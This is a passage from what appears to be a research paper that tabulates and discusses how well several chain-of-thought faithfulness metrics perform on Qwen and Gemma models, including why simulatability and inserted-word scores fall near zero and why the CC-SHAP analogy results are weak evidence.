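| Metric | Facts: Qwen | Facts: Gemma | Analogies: Qwen | Analogies: Gemma | Counting: Qwen | Counting: Gemma | Several steps: Qwen | Several steps: Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | 0.561 | 0.563 | 0.561 | 0.509 | 0.609 | 0.581 | 0.510 | 0.535 |
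| Replacing with dots | 0.824 | 0.280 | 0.554 | 0.551 | 0.432 | 0.266 | 0.515 | 0.470 |
| CC-SHAP | 0.559 | 0.598 | 0.318 | 0.939 | 0.539 | 0.506 | 0.490 | 0.540 |
| Simulatability | 0.013 | 0.077 | 0.008 | 0.007 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| Inserted word | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Zaman and Srivastava expect random guessing to score 0.50, and they report that no metric exceeds this on every model and task. Rewording does exceed 0.50 in all eight columns, but only five of these differences are statistically significant and most are small. No metric did significantly better than chance on questions that need several steps of reasoning.

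The scores near zero come mainly from ties, which count as losses. Simulatability here means predicting the answer to the original question, and both explanations in a pair imply the same answer, so the metric hardly distinguishes them. The inserted-word test gives only a pass or a fail, and both explanations will usually get the same result. If a coin toss settled every tie, these two metrics would score about 0.5. Mayne and colleagues measure simulatability on new questions, so these results don't count against their version. The results do favour metrics with finer scores. When Zaman and Srivastava reduced the dots test to pass or fail, its score for Qwen on facts fell from 0.824 to 0.008.

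The known reasons are also less certain than they seem. In the main experiments, the researchers put the false facts into the prompt and wrote the explanations themselves. They checked that a model had adopted a fact by measuring whether it predicted the matching explanation better than the other one. On the analogies it did so less than half the time, so CC-SHAP's results of 0.939 and 0.318 on that task are weak evidence about how well CC-SHAP works.
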